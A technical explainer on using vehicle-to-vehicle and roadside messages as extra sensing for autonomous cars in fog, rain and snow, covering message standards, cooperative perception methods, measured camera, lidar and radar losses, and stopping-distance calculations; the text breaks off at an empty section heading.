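# Vehicle-to-vehicle communication as extra sensing for autonomous cars in fog, rain and snow

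## How cars share what they sense

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) lets cars exchange radio messages directly, without a cell tower. The messages can trigger warnings for human drivers, and an autonomous car can also use them as an extra sensor alongside its cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). This is most useful in fog, rain and snow, which shorten the range of the onboard sensors.

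Suppose an autonomous car is driving at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) in fog, and a van has stopped in its lane 200 metres ahead. If the car's own sensors can detect the van only from 80 metres, that leaves 3.2 seconds before impact. A radio message about the van, received now, would leave 8 seconds. The message could come from the van itself, reporting its own position, or from another vehicle whose sensors have detected the van. Fog interferes only with the second method, because it also limits the other vehicle's sensors.

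### Status messages and object messages

The simpler way is for the van to broadcast its own position. Europe's format for these status messages is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, revised the CAM standard in May 2026. The American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). A CAM contains the time and the sender's position, motion, dimensions and vehicle type. The receiving car compares these with its own position and motion to estimate the risk of a collision. No sensor has to detect the van, and fog doesn't affect the message's contents because the van gets its position from satellite navigation and its own motion sensors. But the van needs a V2V radio, so this method misses older vans without one, as well as deer and fallen trees.

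Object messages can fill that gap. Say a truck with a V2V radio comes the other way and detects the silent van with its lidar. The truck broadcasts a list of the objects around it, including the van. Unlike a status message, which describes the sender's own state, an object message describes the sender's surroundings (ETSI, 2019). ETSI's examples of what such messages could cover include pedestrians and cyclists without radios, lost cargo and tree limbs on the road. The European format is the Collective Perception Message (CPM). The American one, the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM), comes from SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), where V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", covers messages to and from roadside equipment as well as between cars. Detecting objects with the help of other vehicles' or roadside sensors is called cooperative perception,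 and the truck in this example is a peer of the receiving car.

The truck's lidar has to work in the same fog, though. If it too can detect a van only from 80 metres, the truck must come within 80 metres of the van before it can report it. The benefit therefore depends heavily on where the peer is. A truck beside the van is very useful, but a peer just behind the receiving car probably adds little because it senses from nearly the same spot.

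Fog also makes an empty object list ambiguous, because the road may be clear or the truck's lidar may not have reached far enough. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the standard for the CPM, partly addresses this by letting senders describe the area their sensors cover and their confidence of detecting objects in it. Senders must also send an update when the actual coverage differs from this description in a relevant way. A truck in fog should therefore report a smaller field of view, if its software can detect the reduction.

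### From sensor to driving decision

*Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey by Huang, Liu and colleagues, divides cooperative perception into a stage that each vehicle completes alone and a stage of collaboration. For the van in the fog, the process has seven steps: sensing, detection, encoding, transmission, alignment, fusion and the driving decision.

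The truck's lidar produces a cloud of points, some reflected from the van and, in fog, some from water droplets. A neural network in the truck turns the cloud into boxes, each with a position, heading, length, width and height.

Encoding turns the boxes into a message that other makers' cars can read. A CPM from a vehicle starts with a reference time and a reference position, which is the point on the ground at the centre of the vehicle's front. It then gives the van's position as distances east, north and up from that point, and the time of the measurement as a difference from the reference time. Each position or motion value has an error margin at 95% confidence. Speed, size, object class and a quality score are optional. The quality score combines the time since the truck first detected the object with running averages of the detector's confidence and success rate, so a van that is detected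 only intermittently would get a low score.

Radio capacity is limited, so the sending car must compress its data and send only what is most useful. Either the sender selects these data or the receiving car requests them. The message can still arrive late or not at all.

Alignment means placing the van in the receiving car's coordinates, which requires an accurate position and heading for both the truck and the receiving car. A heading error causes a larger position error the farther away the object is. If the truck's estimate of its own heading is off by one degree, an object 100 metres from it shifts sideways by about 1.7 metres, enough to put the van in the wrong lane. The receiving car also has to correct for the time since the measurement. A stopped van will be in the same place, but a car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so the software must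 predict its current position. It must also keep tracking objects between messages, since ETSI does not require a sender to list every known object in every message.

Fusion combines the aligned objects with the receiving car's own detections. The software has to decide whether two detection boxes represent one van or two, and which position to use. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared detections with and without shared data in the same simulated scenes and found six types of error. In three of them, the car alone had the scene right, but fusion removed a real object, put an object in the wrong place or added a nonexistent one. The other three are the same faults in cases where the car alone was already wrong and sharing did not correct it. In most of the configurations they tested, uncorrected errors outnumbered those that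 fusion introduced.

Finally, the receiving car decides how to respond. It can slow down before its own sensors confirm the van, or wait for confirmation and lose part of the 8 seconds. It is hard to know how far to trust an object that only another vehicle has detected, because braking hard on a motorway for a van that does not exist is itself dangerous.

### How researchers score detections

Most of the experiments on cooperative perception stop at fusion and score the resulting boxes. The scoring has two parts.

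Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true box. It is the area (or volume) where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area (or volume) they cover together. For example, if a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, viewed from above, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is 3 × 2 = 6 square metres. The two boxes together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 square metres, so the IoU is 0.6. Shifting the box half a metre sideways instead also gives 0.6. Researchers count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, so this one would be correct at a threshold of 0.5 but would count as both a miss and a false alarm at 0.7.

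Average precision (AP) combines missed and false detections into one score from 0 to 100. AP@0.7 is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Suppose a detector outputs five boxes for a scene with four cars. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and one car goes undetected. After each box in this ranking, one calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of the four cars found so far.

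| Box | Right? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Guo and colleagues calculate AP by averaging the highest precision found at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). Here that precision is 1 at six levels, 0.75 at two and 0 at three, which gives an AP of 68. If a peer's data add a sixth box that correctly marks the missing car, the precision at the last three levels rises to 0.67 and the AP rises to 86.

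The example also shows a weakness of AP. Deleting the fifth box, a false alarm, would leave the score at 68, because false boxes at the bottom of the confidence ranking don't lower it. A system can therefore score well and still report objects that aren't there.

### Raw data, features or objects

So far the truck has sent finished detections. It could instead send its sensor data or partly processed data. This choice determines how much the truck can help the receiving car and how much the two vehicles must have in common.

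Raw sharing sends the sensor data themselves, such as lidar points or camera images. No information is lost, which could matter in fog. A few weak returns from the truck and a few from the receiving car may together be enough to detect a van, when neither set would be enough alone. Both vehicles need to know their positions precisely, and the receiver must be able to process the sender's type of sensor data, but they don't need the same detection software. Teufel, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *DenoiseCP-Net*, consider raw sharing unsuitable in practice because the volume of data exceeds current bandwidth limits. *SafeCoop* (2025) adds that much of what a car would broadcast is of no use to the others.

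Teufel and colleagues instead divide space into cells of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres and send only the coordinates of cells that contain lidar points. In clear air this greatly reduces the amount of data, because many points fall on the same surfaces and share cells. Fog, rain and snow scatter false points through empty space, where each tends to occupy its own cell. Bad weather can therefore increase the amount of data to send while making the data worse, so they remove the noise before transmission.

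Object sharing sends only the bounding boxes of detected objects, as in a CPM or SDSM. The messages are compact, standards for them already exist, and the two cars can run different software. But the messages leave out weak sensor returns, so if the truck's detector missed the van, the receiving car gets no hint of it, and if the detector made a mistake, the receiving car has little to correct it with. Object sharing is also sensitive to position errors. *CauseCollab* (2026) includes a test on OPV2V, a simulated V2V dataset, with random errors in the vehicles' positions and headings. Object sharing scored an AP@0.5 of 94.3 without errors and 56.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4 (by the usual convention, metres for position and degrees for heading). At the looser IoU threshold of 0.3, the score at that error level was still 83.0, so most of the objects were still detected but in the wrong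 place.

Feature sharing lies between sharing raw data and sharing finished boxes. A detection network processes its input in layers, and partway through it holds a grid of the scene from above, with a list of numbers, called features, in each cell. Features can preserve weak evidence that a finished box would omit, while taking up less space than raw data. But their meaning depends on the network's training. Maleki and Radha (2026) point out in *PEARL* that even two networks with the same architecture produce mismatched features if their makers trained them on different data. A number that responds to the edges of vehicles in one network may respond to something else in the other. Feature sharing therefore normally needs compatible networks in both cars, which Teufel and colleagues call impractical for real traffic. A software update by one manufacturer can also make compatible networks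 incompatible.

To remedy this, researchers have either retrained the networks towards a common set of features or added an "interpreter", a small network that translates a peer's features into the receiving car's. Maleki and Radha's system stores several interpreters and picks the one whose output most resembles the receiving car's own features. The comparison takes 1.67 milliseconds on average, and choosing this way improved AP@0.7 by 8.2% over choosing at random. Maleki and Radha warn that a car with a poorly matched interpreter may do worse than it would alone.

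None of the three levels clearly has the best detection scores. With lidar on every car in OPV2V, Guo and colleagues measured an AP@0.5 of 96 for raw sharing, 96 for object sharing and between 87 and 96 for four feature-sharing methods. However, object sharing added an average of 1.1 phantom objects per frame that the car did not have when working alone, while raw sharing added none. Guo and colleagues did not test the effects of weather, and their results provide little evidence about which level works best when every sensor is performing poorly.

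### Roadside units as peers

Cars can also exchange messages with roadside units, whose sensors typically sit on poles or gantries. This is called vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the example of an intersection with traffic lights where roadside equipment detects a pedestrian hidden from an approaching vehicle and alerts the vehicle. Cars and roadside units can both use the CPM and SDSM formats, and a roadside unit can also merge the object messages it receives into a new one.

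Many studies of bad weather use roadside units as peers, so their results do not apply directly to V2V. A roadside unit does not move, so engineers can survey its position once, which removes much of the alignment problem. Its sensors are mounted on a pole and can see over vehicles that would block a car's view. However, it helps only where someone has installed one, which may not include the country road with the van. When Guo and colleagues gave the receiving car a single peer, either a vehicle or a roadside unit, it performed better than the car alone in both cases. Vehicles were better peers for sharing features and objects, while roadside units were better for sharing raw data.

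### The same car, with and without shared data

Measuring what V2V adds in fog requires comparing the same car with and without shared data in the same fog. Many published studies make other comparisons. For example, a car might score 80 in clear air and 50 in fog on its own, and 90 and 70 with shared data. A robustness study would report that the cooperative system loses 20 points in fog, but the shared data also raise the car's score in fog by 20 points, twice the gain in clear air. A study that only ranks one fusion method above another doesn't show whether either beats the car alone.

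A fair comparison also requires the single car to have the same sensors and a detector with the same training on bad weather. Otherwise, the gain may come from the training rather than from cooperation. Cooperation does not guarantee a gain, either. When Guo and colleagues mixed lidar cars and camera cars, whether cooperation beat a single lidar car depended on the fusion model.

A gain from sharing sensor data holds only for the data rate and message age at which it was measured. Message age is the time between a sensor taking a measurement and the receiving car using it. Guo and colleagues ran cooperative systems in a driving simulator with delays of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds and position errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis, and concluded that the systems were not robust to these delays and errors.

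## Cameras, lidar and radar measured in fog, rain and snow

How much another car's data can help in bad weather depends on how much the weather degrades the receiving car's own sensors. Researchers have measured this degradation on closed tracks with whole cars, outdoors in natural weather, and in chambers where fog machines and sprinklers produce a chosen amount of fog or rain. Chamber tests can be repeated but use artificial fog and rain, while outdoor tests use real weather that researchers can't control or reproduce.

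### Cameras

In fog, light from the stopped van has to pass through droplets that scatter part of it away from the camera. The same droplets scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a grey veil over the image. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the loss is exponential. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset, calculate the brightness of each camera pixel with Koschmieder's law:

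I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and t is the fraction of light that gets through. The extinction coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. The van and the road just behind it are at nearly the same distance, so the fog adds the same amount of light to both. The difference in brightness between them therefore shrinks to t times its clear-air value.

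Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting t to 0.05 gives a visibility of ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Fog with a β of 0.03 per metre has a visibility of 100 metres. In that fog the van keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 9% at 80 metres and 0.25% at 200 metres.

The contrast a camera needs depends on the detection software. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment that connected cameras and detection software to a simulated environment. In that experiment, the rate of missed objects rose by up to 40% at night or in fog.

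In rain and snow, the worst problem for a camera may be water or ice on its lens. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single drop can distort or block enough of the image to make it useless, and snowflakes can melt on the lens and refreeze as an opaque layer. Measurements can easily leave out these effects. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, ran cameras, lidars and radars outdoors at Cardington in England from January 2022 to March 2024. They scored the camera on how sharply it reproduced a high-contrast edge, but dropped images in which water on the window hid the target. Their camera scores therefore reflect the effect of weather between the camera and the target better than the effect of water on the camera itself.

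Low sun can also blind a camera, and snow can hide the lane markings that most cars steer by.

### Lidar

A lidar supplies its own light, which has to cross the fog twice. The fraction that remains after the round trip to an object at distance R is e^(−2βR). The return falls to 5% of its clear-air strength at half the visibility distance and to 0.25% at the full visibility distance.

Fog also creates false returns, because the droplets reflect some of the laser light back. According to Panwar and colleagues, when the fog's reflection is stronger than the target's weakened one, the lidar records a point in the fog in front of the car instead of one on the target.

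Zhang and colleagues describe lidar tests in a weather chamber at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, with a person as the target. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, calculated the fog's density and the lidar's maximum range from the false returns in two recordings from a real vehicle in heavy fog. *MVDFusion* repeats an earlier figure for the Velodyne HDL-32E lidar. The table compares these results, using 3/β to convert fog density to visibility in the last two rows.

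| Reported by | Visibility | Lidar range | Range divided by visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, dense fog | 17 m | 13 m | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, lighter fog | 162 m | 47 m | 0.3 |
| *MVDFusion* | 37 m | 15 m | 0.4 |
| Lee | 14 m | 17–19 m | 1.2–1.4 |

Lidar range is not a fixed multiple of visibility, partly because reflected light spreads out on its way back. Even in clear air, a person at 47 metres returns about 13 times less light than one at 13 metres. When this effect is included, the signals in the two chamber tests come out within about a third of each other, so these two results fit the attenuation law quite well. The other two results are harder to reconcile, because Lee's range is longer than the Velodyne's even though the fog was more than two and a half times as dense. Different lidars, targets and definitions of "range" could all contribute. For example,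 the person at 13 metres in the chamber returned very few points, probably too few to recognise.

All four ranges are short for a car travelling at 25 metres per second, which covers the longest of them, 47 metres, in under two seconds. A lidar would probably detect a van from somewhat farther away than a person, because a van is a bigger target.

In Lee's tests, a calculation from single lidar frames predicted the distance at which the lidar would first detect an object, with an average error of 2 metres. The calculation ran about 14 times a second. Lee's method could also help peer vehicles, which need to estimate this distance before they can report a reduced field of view.

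Real fog is often patchy, so *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put local fog between a lidar and parked vehicles. Each laser ray lost a different amount of light, so parts of a vehicle could disappear while others remained. In the dataset's hardest category, the vehicle's returns fell below 40% of their clear-air strength. Patchy fog probably makes V2V more useful, because a peer on the far side of a patch may have a clear view of what the patch hides from the receiving car.

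Ordinary rain weakens lidar much less than fog does. In work that Zhang and colleagues cite, drops in the air removed almost none of the signal, while drops on the lidar's window removed 25% to 50%. In the Japanese chamber, lidars detected targets 24 metres away at both 30 and 80 millimetres of rain an hour, with different amounts of noise. However, most recorded the sprinkler water as vertical columns, which natural rain does not form. In another experiment in the survey, which used a laser range finder and a home-made rain simulator, the reflected signal dropped significantly at 40 millimetres an hour.

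Fewer tests have covered snow. In Finland and Sweden, researchers drove a car with lidar behind another vehicle on snowy ground. Snow whirled up by the two vehicles left holes in the lidar's view ahead and behind. Zhang and colleagues found similar holes in Canadian road recordings with no vehicle close ahead, and suggest that either whirling snow or flakes and meltwater on the lidar's window caused them. Neither observation gives a detection range.

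### Radar

Engineers often describe radar as unaffected by weather, which is nearly true for fog. Most car radars work near 77 GHz, at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, so even the largest are a hundred times smaller than the wave and barely disturb it. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data unchanged in their simulated fog. They found that adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every fog density, though their simulation assumed that radar would keep working.

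A study that measures the benefit of shared V2V data in fog against a car with only lidar may find a large gain, but adding radar to the car could have provided some of that gain.

Rain affects radar because raindrops are often millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) distinguishes two effects: attenuation, which weakens the signal on its way to the target and back, and backscatter from the drops, which adds interference that can hide a weak echo. Radar loses a pedestrian sooner than a truck because a pedestrian reflects less of the signal.

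Radar engineers measure these losses in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues report that 77 GHz radar loses about 10 dB per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour and about 6 dB per kilometre in snowfall of 10 millimetres an hour. They give about 35 dB per kilometre for lidar where visibility is below 500 metres, and the attenuation law gives 130 dB per kilometre for light in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The rain loss is modest over the distances a car's radar covers. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect a target at 175 metres in dry air should still detect it at about 148 metres in this rain.

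Smith and colleagues measured a far larger loss. On 20 October 2022, in rain of more than 100 millimetres an hour, the radar echo from a reflector 175 metres away fell by 20 dB, which almost hid it. On a calm morning, the echoes varied by less than 1 dB most of the time. They pointed a 76–77 GHz radar at fixed reflectors up to 250 metres away and recorded the rain with five instruments that count and size the drops. As a reference, they measured the loss in the air with a separate 77 GHz transmitter and receiver 150 metres apart.

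Rain in the air probably doesn't explain all of this. At that day's peak rate of 112 millimetres an hour, attenuation would come to about 16 dB over the 350-metre round trip, even if it rose in proportion to the rain rate. Some hail also fell. The echo took time to recover after the rain had passed, which suggests there was water on the radar's cover or on the reflector. A loss of 20 dB at the cover alone would cut a 250-metre range to about 80 metres. Rain this heavy is rare, however. Smith and colleagues call it the heaviest the UK typically experiences.

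An earlier simulation of attenuation, backscatter and receiver noise, also in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, showed a single-digit loss in signal quality in rain of 100 millimetres an hour. The difference from the 20 dB measured outdoors suggests that models of falling rain can leave out much of what affects a radar on a real car.

Frost and ice can be worse still. Long-range radars often sit behind the badge at the front of the car, and *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* explains that even a thin layer of ice there reflects and scatters both the outgoing and returning signals. The usual remedy is a heater, but its metal also blocks microwaves unless engineers design it specially.

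Radar locates objects only coarsely, even in perfect conditions. The angle of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a 4-millimetre wave and a 10-centimetre antenna, the beam is about 4 metres wide at 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A radar may therefore detect the van through fog without showing whether it is in the car's lane or on the hard shoulder. The van's own status message could settle this if its satellite position is accurate enough. Newer 4D radars measure vertical angle as well as range, horizontal angle and speed, which helps to distinguish a van from a sign above the road.

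Road recordings show how these losses affect detection. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested several detectors on K-Radar, a dataset of real drives recorded with lidar and 4D radar. They trained the detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them in these and other conditions. L4DR, which combines lidar and radar, had an average precision (AP) for boxes seen from above of 68 in normal weather, 68 in rain, 56 in sleet and 32 in heavy snow. RTNH, a detector designed for 4D radar alone, scored 36 in normal weather and 32 in heavy snow. When box height also counted, RTNH scored 22 in normal weather and 11 in heavy snow.

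Weather is only part of the reason for these differences. L4DR scored 81 in fog, well above its score in normal weather, so the foggy drives must have contained easier scenes. The detectors also had no snow in their training data. Smith and colleagues add that K-Radar lacks accurate weather measurements, so the severity of its "heavy snow" is unknown.

### Five cars on a closed track

Sensor losses matter only if they change what the car does. Neumeister and Pape (2019) tested five production cars on a closed track in Ohio for *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, a report for the US Department of Transportation. They tested cars A, B and C in March 2018 and cars D and E in the winter of 2019. The cars could steer and keep their distance, but needed an attentive driver. All had cameras, four had radar, and none received data from outside.

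In the rain tests, nozzles sprayed about 300 metres of track while each of three cars followed another car at 32 or 48 km/h. All three lost track of the car ahead at times. Car A lost it for up to 2 seconds and sped up by about 3 km/h, and car C sped up by almost 8 km/h before it found the lead car again. Car B braked hard on every run, as if the spray were a stopped obstacle. In a stop-and-go test, car B kept about 2 metres from the lead car on dry runs, but on two of three wet runs it came within a metre, once within 27 centimetres, and the driver had to step in.

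Car B relied on fewer sensors than the others and was probably the one without radar. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), a summary of the results, concludes that rain and ice disturbed the cars with both radar and cameras less consistently than the car with only cameras. However, the comparison includes only one camera-only car. Status messages from the lead car could in principle have bridged the 2-second gaps, but the test did not include V2V.

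The results differed between artificial and natural snow. Cars D and E kept track of the lead car through the narrow plume of a snow gun. In natural snowfall, car C's adaptive cruise control would not switch on, and the car displayed the message "Reduced Radar Visibility". The natural snowfall result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the snow gun was too mild a test.

Neumeister and Pape tested three cars with about 6 millimetres of ice on the sensors, which disabled all three, and then scraped the ice off in stages. With a clear camera and a thin layer of ice on the radar, car A worked again, but its smallest gap to the lead car was only about half its dry-weather length. With a clear radar and thin ice in front of the camera, car C's smallest gap averaged 1.3 metres, compared with 4.3 metres on dry runs. Car B never worked with any ice on its sensors.

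Snow on the road had a less obvious effect. Car E stayed in its lane on 6 of 7 runs when snow fully covered the lane markings, and on all 7 when the snow was patchy. Car D left the lane on every run with full cover, but it had done the same on the clear road. The car recognised "lane lines" more often with full cover (4 of 7 runs) than with patchy snow (1 of 9). Neumeister and Pape think the edge of the snow stood out better against the road than the paint did.

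Sun glare made little difference to cars C and E. Car D prompted the driver to take over the steering on 2 of its 7 runs, both near the strongest glare. Cars A and B could not follow the test curve even without glare.

Each condition was tested in at most nine runs, and in one case a single run, so these results show which failures can happen but not how often. The cars were 2016 and 2018 models, and the test did not include fog. In a follow-up, *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz tested newer functions, including detecting a stopped car, on roads covered in snow and ice. They concluded that automated vehicles need redundant sensing.

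### Losses by sensor and weather

| Sensor and weather | Measured or calculated loss | Setting | Gaps and disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, fog | Contrast down to 5% at the visibility distance; up to 40% more missed objects | Attenuation law; simulated scenes | No detection range from the road |
| Camera, rain | One drop can make the image useless | Survey | No detection range; the outdoor test left out images with the target hidden by drops |
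| Camera, snow and ice | Gap to the lead car down from 4.3 to 1.3 m with thin ice in front of the camera | Closed track | Patchy snow hid lane lines from one car more often than full cover did |
| Lidar, fog | Range of 13 to 47 m at visibilities of 14 to 162 m | Chamber and vehicle recordings | Range varies from 0.3 to 1.4 times visibility |
| Lidar, rain | 25–50% of the signal lost to drops on the window | Survey | Chamber targets still detected at 24 m in 80 mm/h, but another test found a significant signal loss at 40 mm/h |
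| Lidar, snow | Holes in the view ahead and behind | Road | No detection range; cause uncertain |
| Radar, fog | Close to none at 77 GHz | Physical theory and published measurements | Zhang and colleagues rate the effect as slight, not negligible, when visibility is below 100 m |
| Radar, rain | About 10 dB/km at 25 mm/h; 20 dB on a target at 175 m above 100 mm/h | Published attenuation data; outdoor test site | Simulation gave a single-digit loss at 100 mm/h |
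| Radar, snow and ice | About 6 dB/km in snowfall of 10 mm/h; thick ice on the sensors disabled the cars | Estimate from measurements; closed track | No loss of tracking in artificial snow, but one car refused to start cruise control in natural snow |
| Lidar with 4D radar, heavy snow | AP down from 68 to 32 | Road | Different scenes, no snow in training, snowfall rate unknown |

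## Calculations of warning distance, delay and the share of equipped cars

A sensor range of 40 or 60 metres is enough only if the car can stop within that distance. Rain and snow lengthen the stopping distance because they reduce the road's grip. Comparing sensor range with stopping distance shows when a radio warning comes early enough to prevent a collision and how much delay is acceptable.

### Stopping distance

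A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during its reaction time t, before the brakes act. The brakes then have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the car's mass. On a level road, the tyres can brake with a force of at most μmg. Here g is 9.81 m/s², and μ, the friction coefficient, measures the grip between tyre and road. Braking over a distance s removes an energy of μmgs. Setting this equal to ½mv² gives s = v²/(2μg), and the mass cancels out. The total stopping distance is

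d = vt + v²/(2μg)

At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), a car with a reaction time of half a second travels 14 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 56 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7), 98 metres on a wet road (μ = 0.4) and 197 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). The total stopping distances are 70, 112 and 211 metres.

A computer reaction time of half a second is consistent with *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that steer and brake a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. A system approved for 100 km/h must detect obstacles at least 90 metres ahead, a figure based on braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes 77 metres, which leaves 13 metres, or just under half a second, for the reaction.

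The three friction values are at the cautious end of the published ranges. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) gives 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete, 0.4 to 0.5 when wet, and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, used 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. *muSync-GS* (2026), which generates videos of driving in bad weather, used 0.82 for dry road, 0.34 for flooded road and 0.24 for snow.

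Braking tests with real cars often show more grip. *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests* (Müller and Müller) reports 2,080 full-braking tests at 32 places on public roads in and around Berlin. Friction ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and was lower on moist and wet surfaces, but not below about 0.5. *Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty* (Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports friction of about 1.0 on the wet asphalt of a test track and 0.33 to 0.44 on packed snow with winter tyres, at speeds up to about 65 km/h. The table shows what these values would mean at 100 km/h.

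| Surface | Friction coefficient | Calculated stopping distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt, Berlin roads | 0.66–1.05 | 51–73 m |
| Wet asphalt, test track | about 1.0 | 52 m |
| Wet asphalt or concrete, published range | 0.4–0.5 | 93–112 m |
| Flooded road, *muSync-GS* | 0.34 | 130 m |
| Packed snow, winter tyres, test track | 0.33–0.44 | 103–133 m |
| Packed snow, published range | 0.2–0.3 | 145–211 m |
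| Ice, published range | 0.1–0.2 | 211–407 m |

The 211-metre figure therefore applies to very slippery snow or to ice with relatively good grip. A car with good winter tyres on packed snow might need little more than half that distance.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the car brakes at its maximum throughout. *OSC2Runner* (2026), a tool for running test scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, compared it with a detailed physics simulation of a car braking from 80 km/h. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the formula predicted 70.5 metres and the simulated car needed 125.4. On a dry road the two distances were 20.6 and 28.3 metres. To account for hills, the Danish road standard, as Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) describes it, adds the gradient of the road to the friction coefficient. On a 5% downhill slope, a coefficient of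 0.2 drops to 0.15 and the stopping distance at 100 km/h rises from 211 to 276 metres.

A car also has to estimate the friction of the road ahead, and on slippery roads small errors in that estimate have large effects. Karyotakis and colleagues braked repeatedly on a basalt surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.2, and the results varied by only 0.02. But if a car travelling at 60 km/h leaves just enough distance to stop at the average friction, and the actual friction is the lowest measured, it would hit the obstacle at 14 km/h. An early warning gives the car extra distance to allow for such errors.

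### The safe speed for a given sensor range

Solving the same formula for v gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within a distance d:

v = √((μgt)² + 2μgd) − μgt

Suppose the car's own sensors reach 60 metres in fog, somewhat farther than researchers have measured for lidar. The safe speed is then 92 km/h on a dry road, 71 km/h on a wet road and 52 km/h on snow. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h when it detects a stopped van, it hits the van at 73 km/h on the wet road and at 87 km/h on snow.

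Road operators can use this calculation to set speed limits. In *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Sadek and Qiao (2026) applied it to motorways around Buffalo, New York, using the road grip and visibility that a weather station recorded every ten minutes. They added a safety gap that grows with speed and capped visibility at 151 metres, even in clear air.

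UN Regulation No. 157 has a similar rule for automated cars. It states that a car cannot always brake at 5 m/s² on a slippery road, and it requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. A car that follows this rule can stop for the van without V2V, but it has to drive at 52 km/h on the snowy road.

SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cites a simulator study in which drivers slowed down in fog, but often not enough to react in time to a braking car or a pedestrian. The Dutch weather service considers visibility below 200 metres dangerous and says that below 50 metres people have to drive at walking pace. For a detection range of 50 metres on a wet road, the formula gives 65 km/h. This is far above walking pace, probably in part because people react more slowly than computers and recognise an unlit obstacle only when it is much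 closer than the visibility distance.

### A warning from a car ahead

In the next case, a peer is driving 150 metres ahead of the receiving car in the same fog. Its sensors detect the stopped van from 40 metres. At that moment the receiving car is 150 + 40 = 190 metres from the van, more than three times its own sensor range.

On the wet road, the receiving car needs 112 metres to stop from 100 km/h and has 78 metres to spare. On snow it needs 211 metres, so it still hits the van, but at 32 km/h instead of 87 km/h. It would stop in time if it were driving at no more than 95 km/h, or if the peer were at least 171 metres ahead.

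Fog shortens only part of this warning distance. If the fog thickens enough to halve the range of both cars' sensors, the receiving car's own range drops from 60 to 30 metres, but the shared range drops only from 190 to 170 metres. V2V therefore gives the greatest relative benefit in the densest fog, provided that the peer is far enough ahead.

The peer gains nothing from this exchange. With a sensor range of 40 metres, it can safely drive at 57 km/h on the wet road and 42 km/h on snow. If it too is driving at 100 km/h, it will probably crash into the van while its message keeps the car behind from crashing. The receiving car can't help the peer because it is 150 metres back with a sensor range of 60 metres, so it can't detect the peer or the road ahead of it. In general, a follower g metres behind with sensor range r can see only r − g metres past the peer, which is always less than the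 peer can see if both have equal sensors.

The first car in a line needs a warning from somewhere else. The van could transmit its own position, or an oncoming car could detect the van at close range and send a warning, perhaps while the receiving car is still hundreds of metres away. In both cases the range of the radio sets the warning distance, and 211 metres would be enough even on the snow in this example. A roadside unit near the van could also provide the warning.

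With V2V, the receiving car could safely drive at 95 km/h on snow instead of 52 only if it could count on a warning about every hazard. It can't, because some hazards have no radio and no peer nearby. A peer straight ahead provides some evidence that the road is clear, because it has just driven over it. But at 100 km/h, that evidence is 5.4 seconds old when the receiving car gets there, and a deer or another car may have entered the lane. If the peer slows to a speed that is safe for its own sensors, the cars behind it also have to slow down. V2V is therefore most useful as protection for cars that are already going too fast, for example when they enter a fog bank from clear air.

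### Two effects of delay

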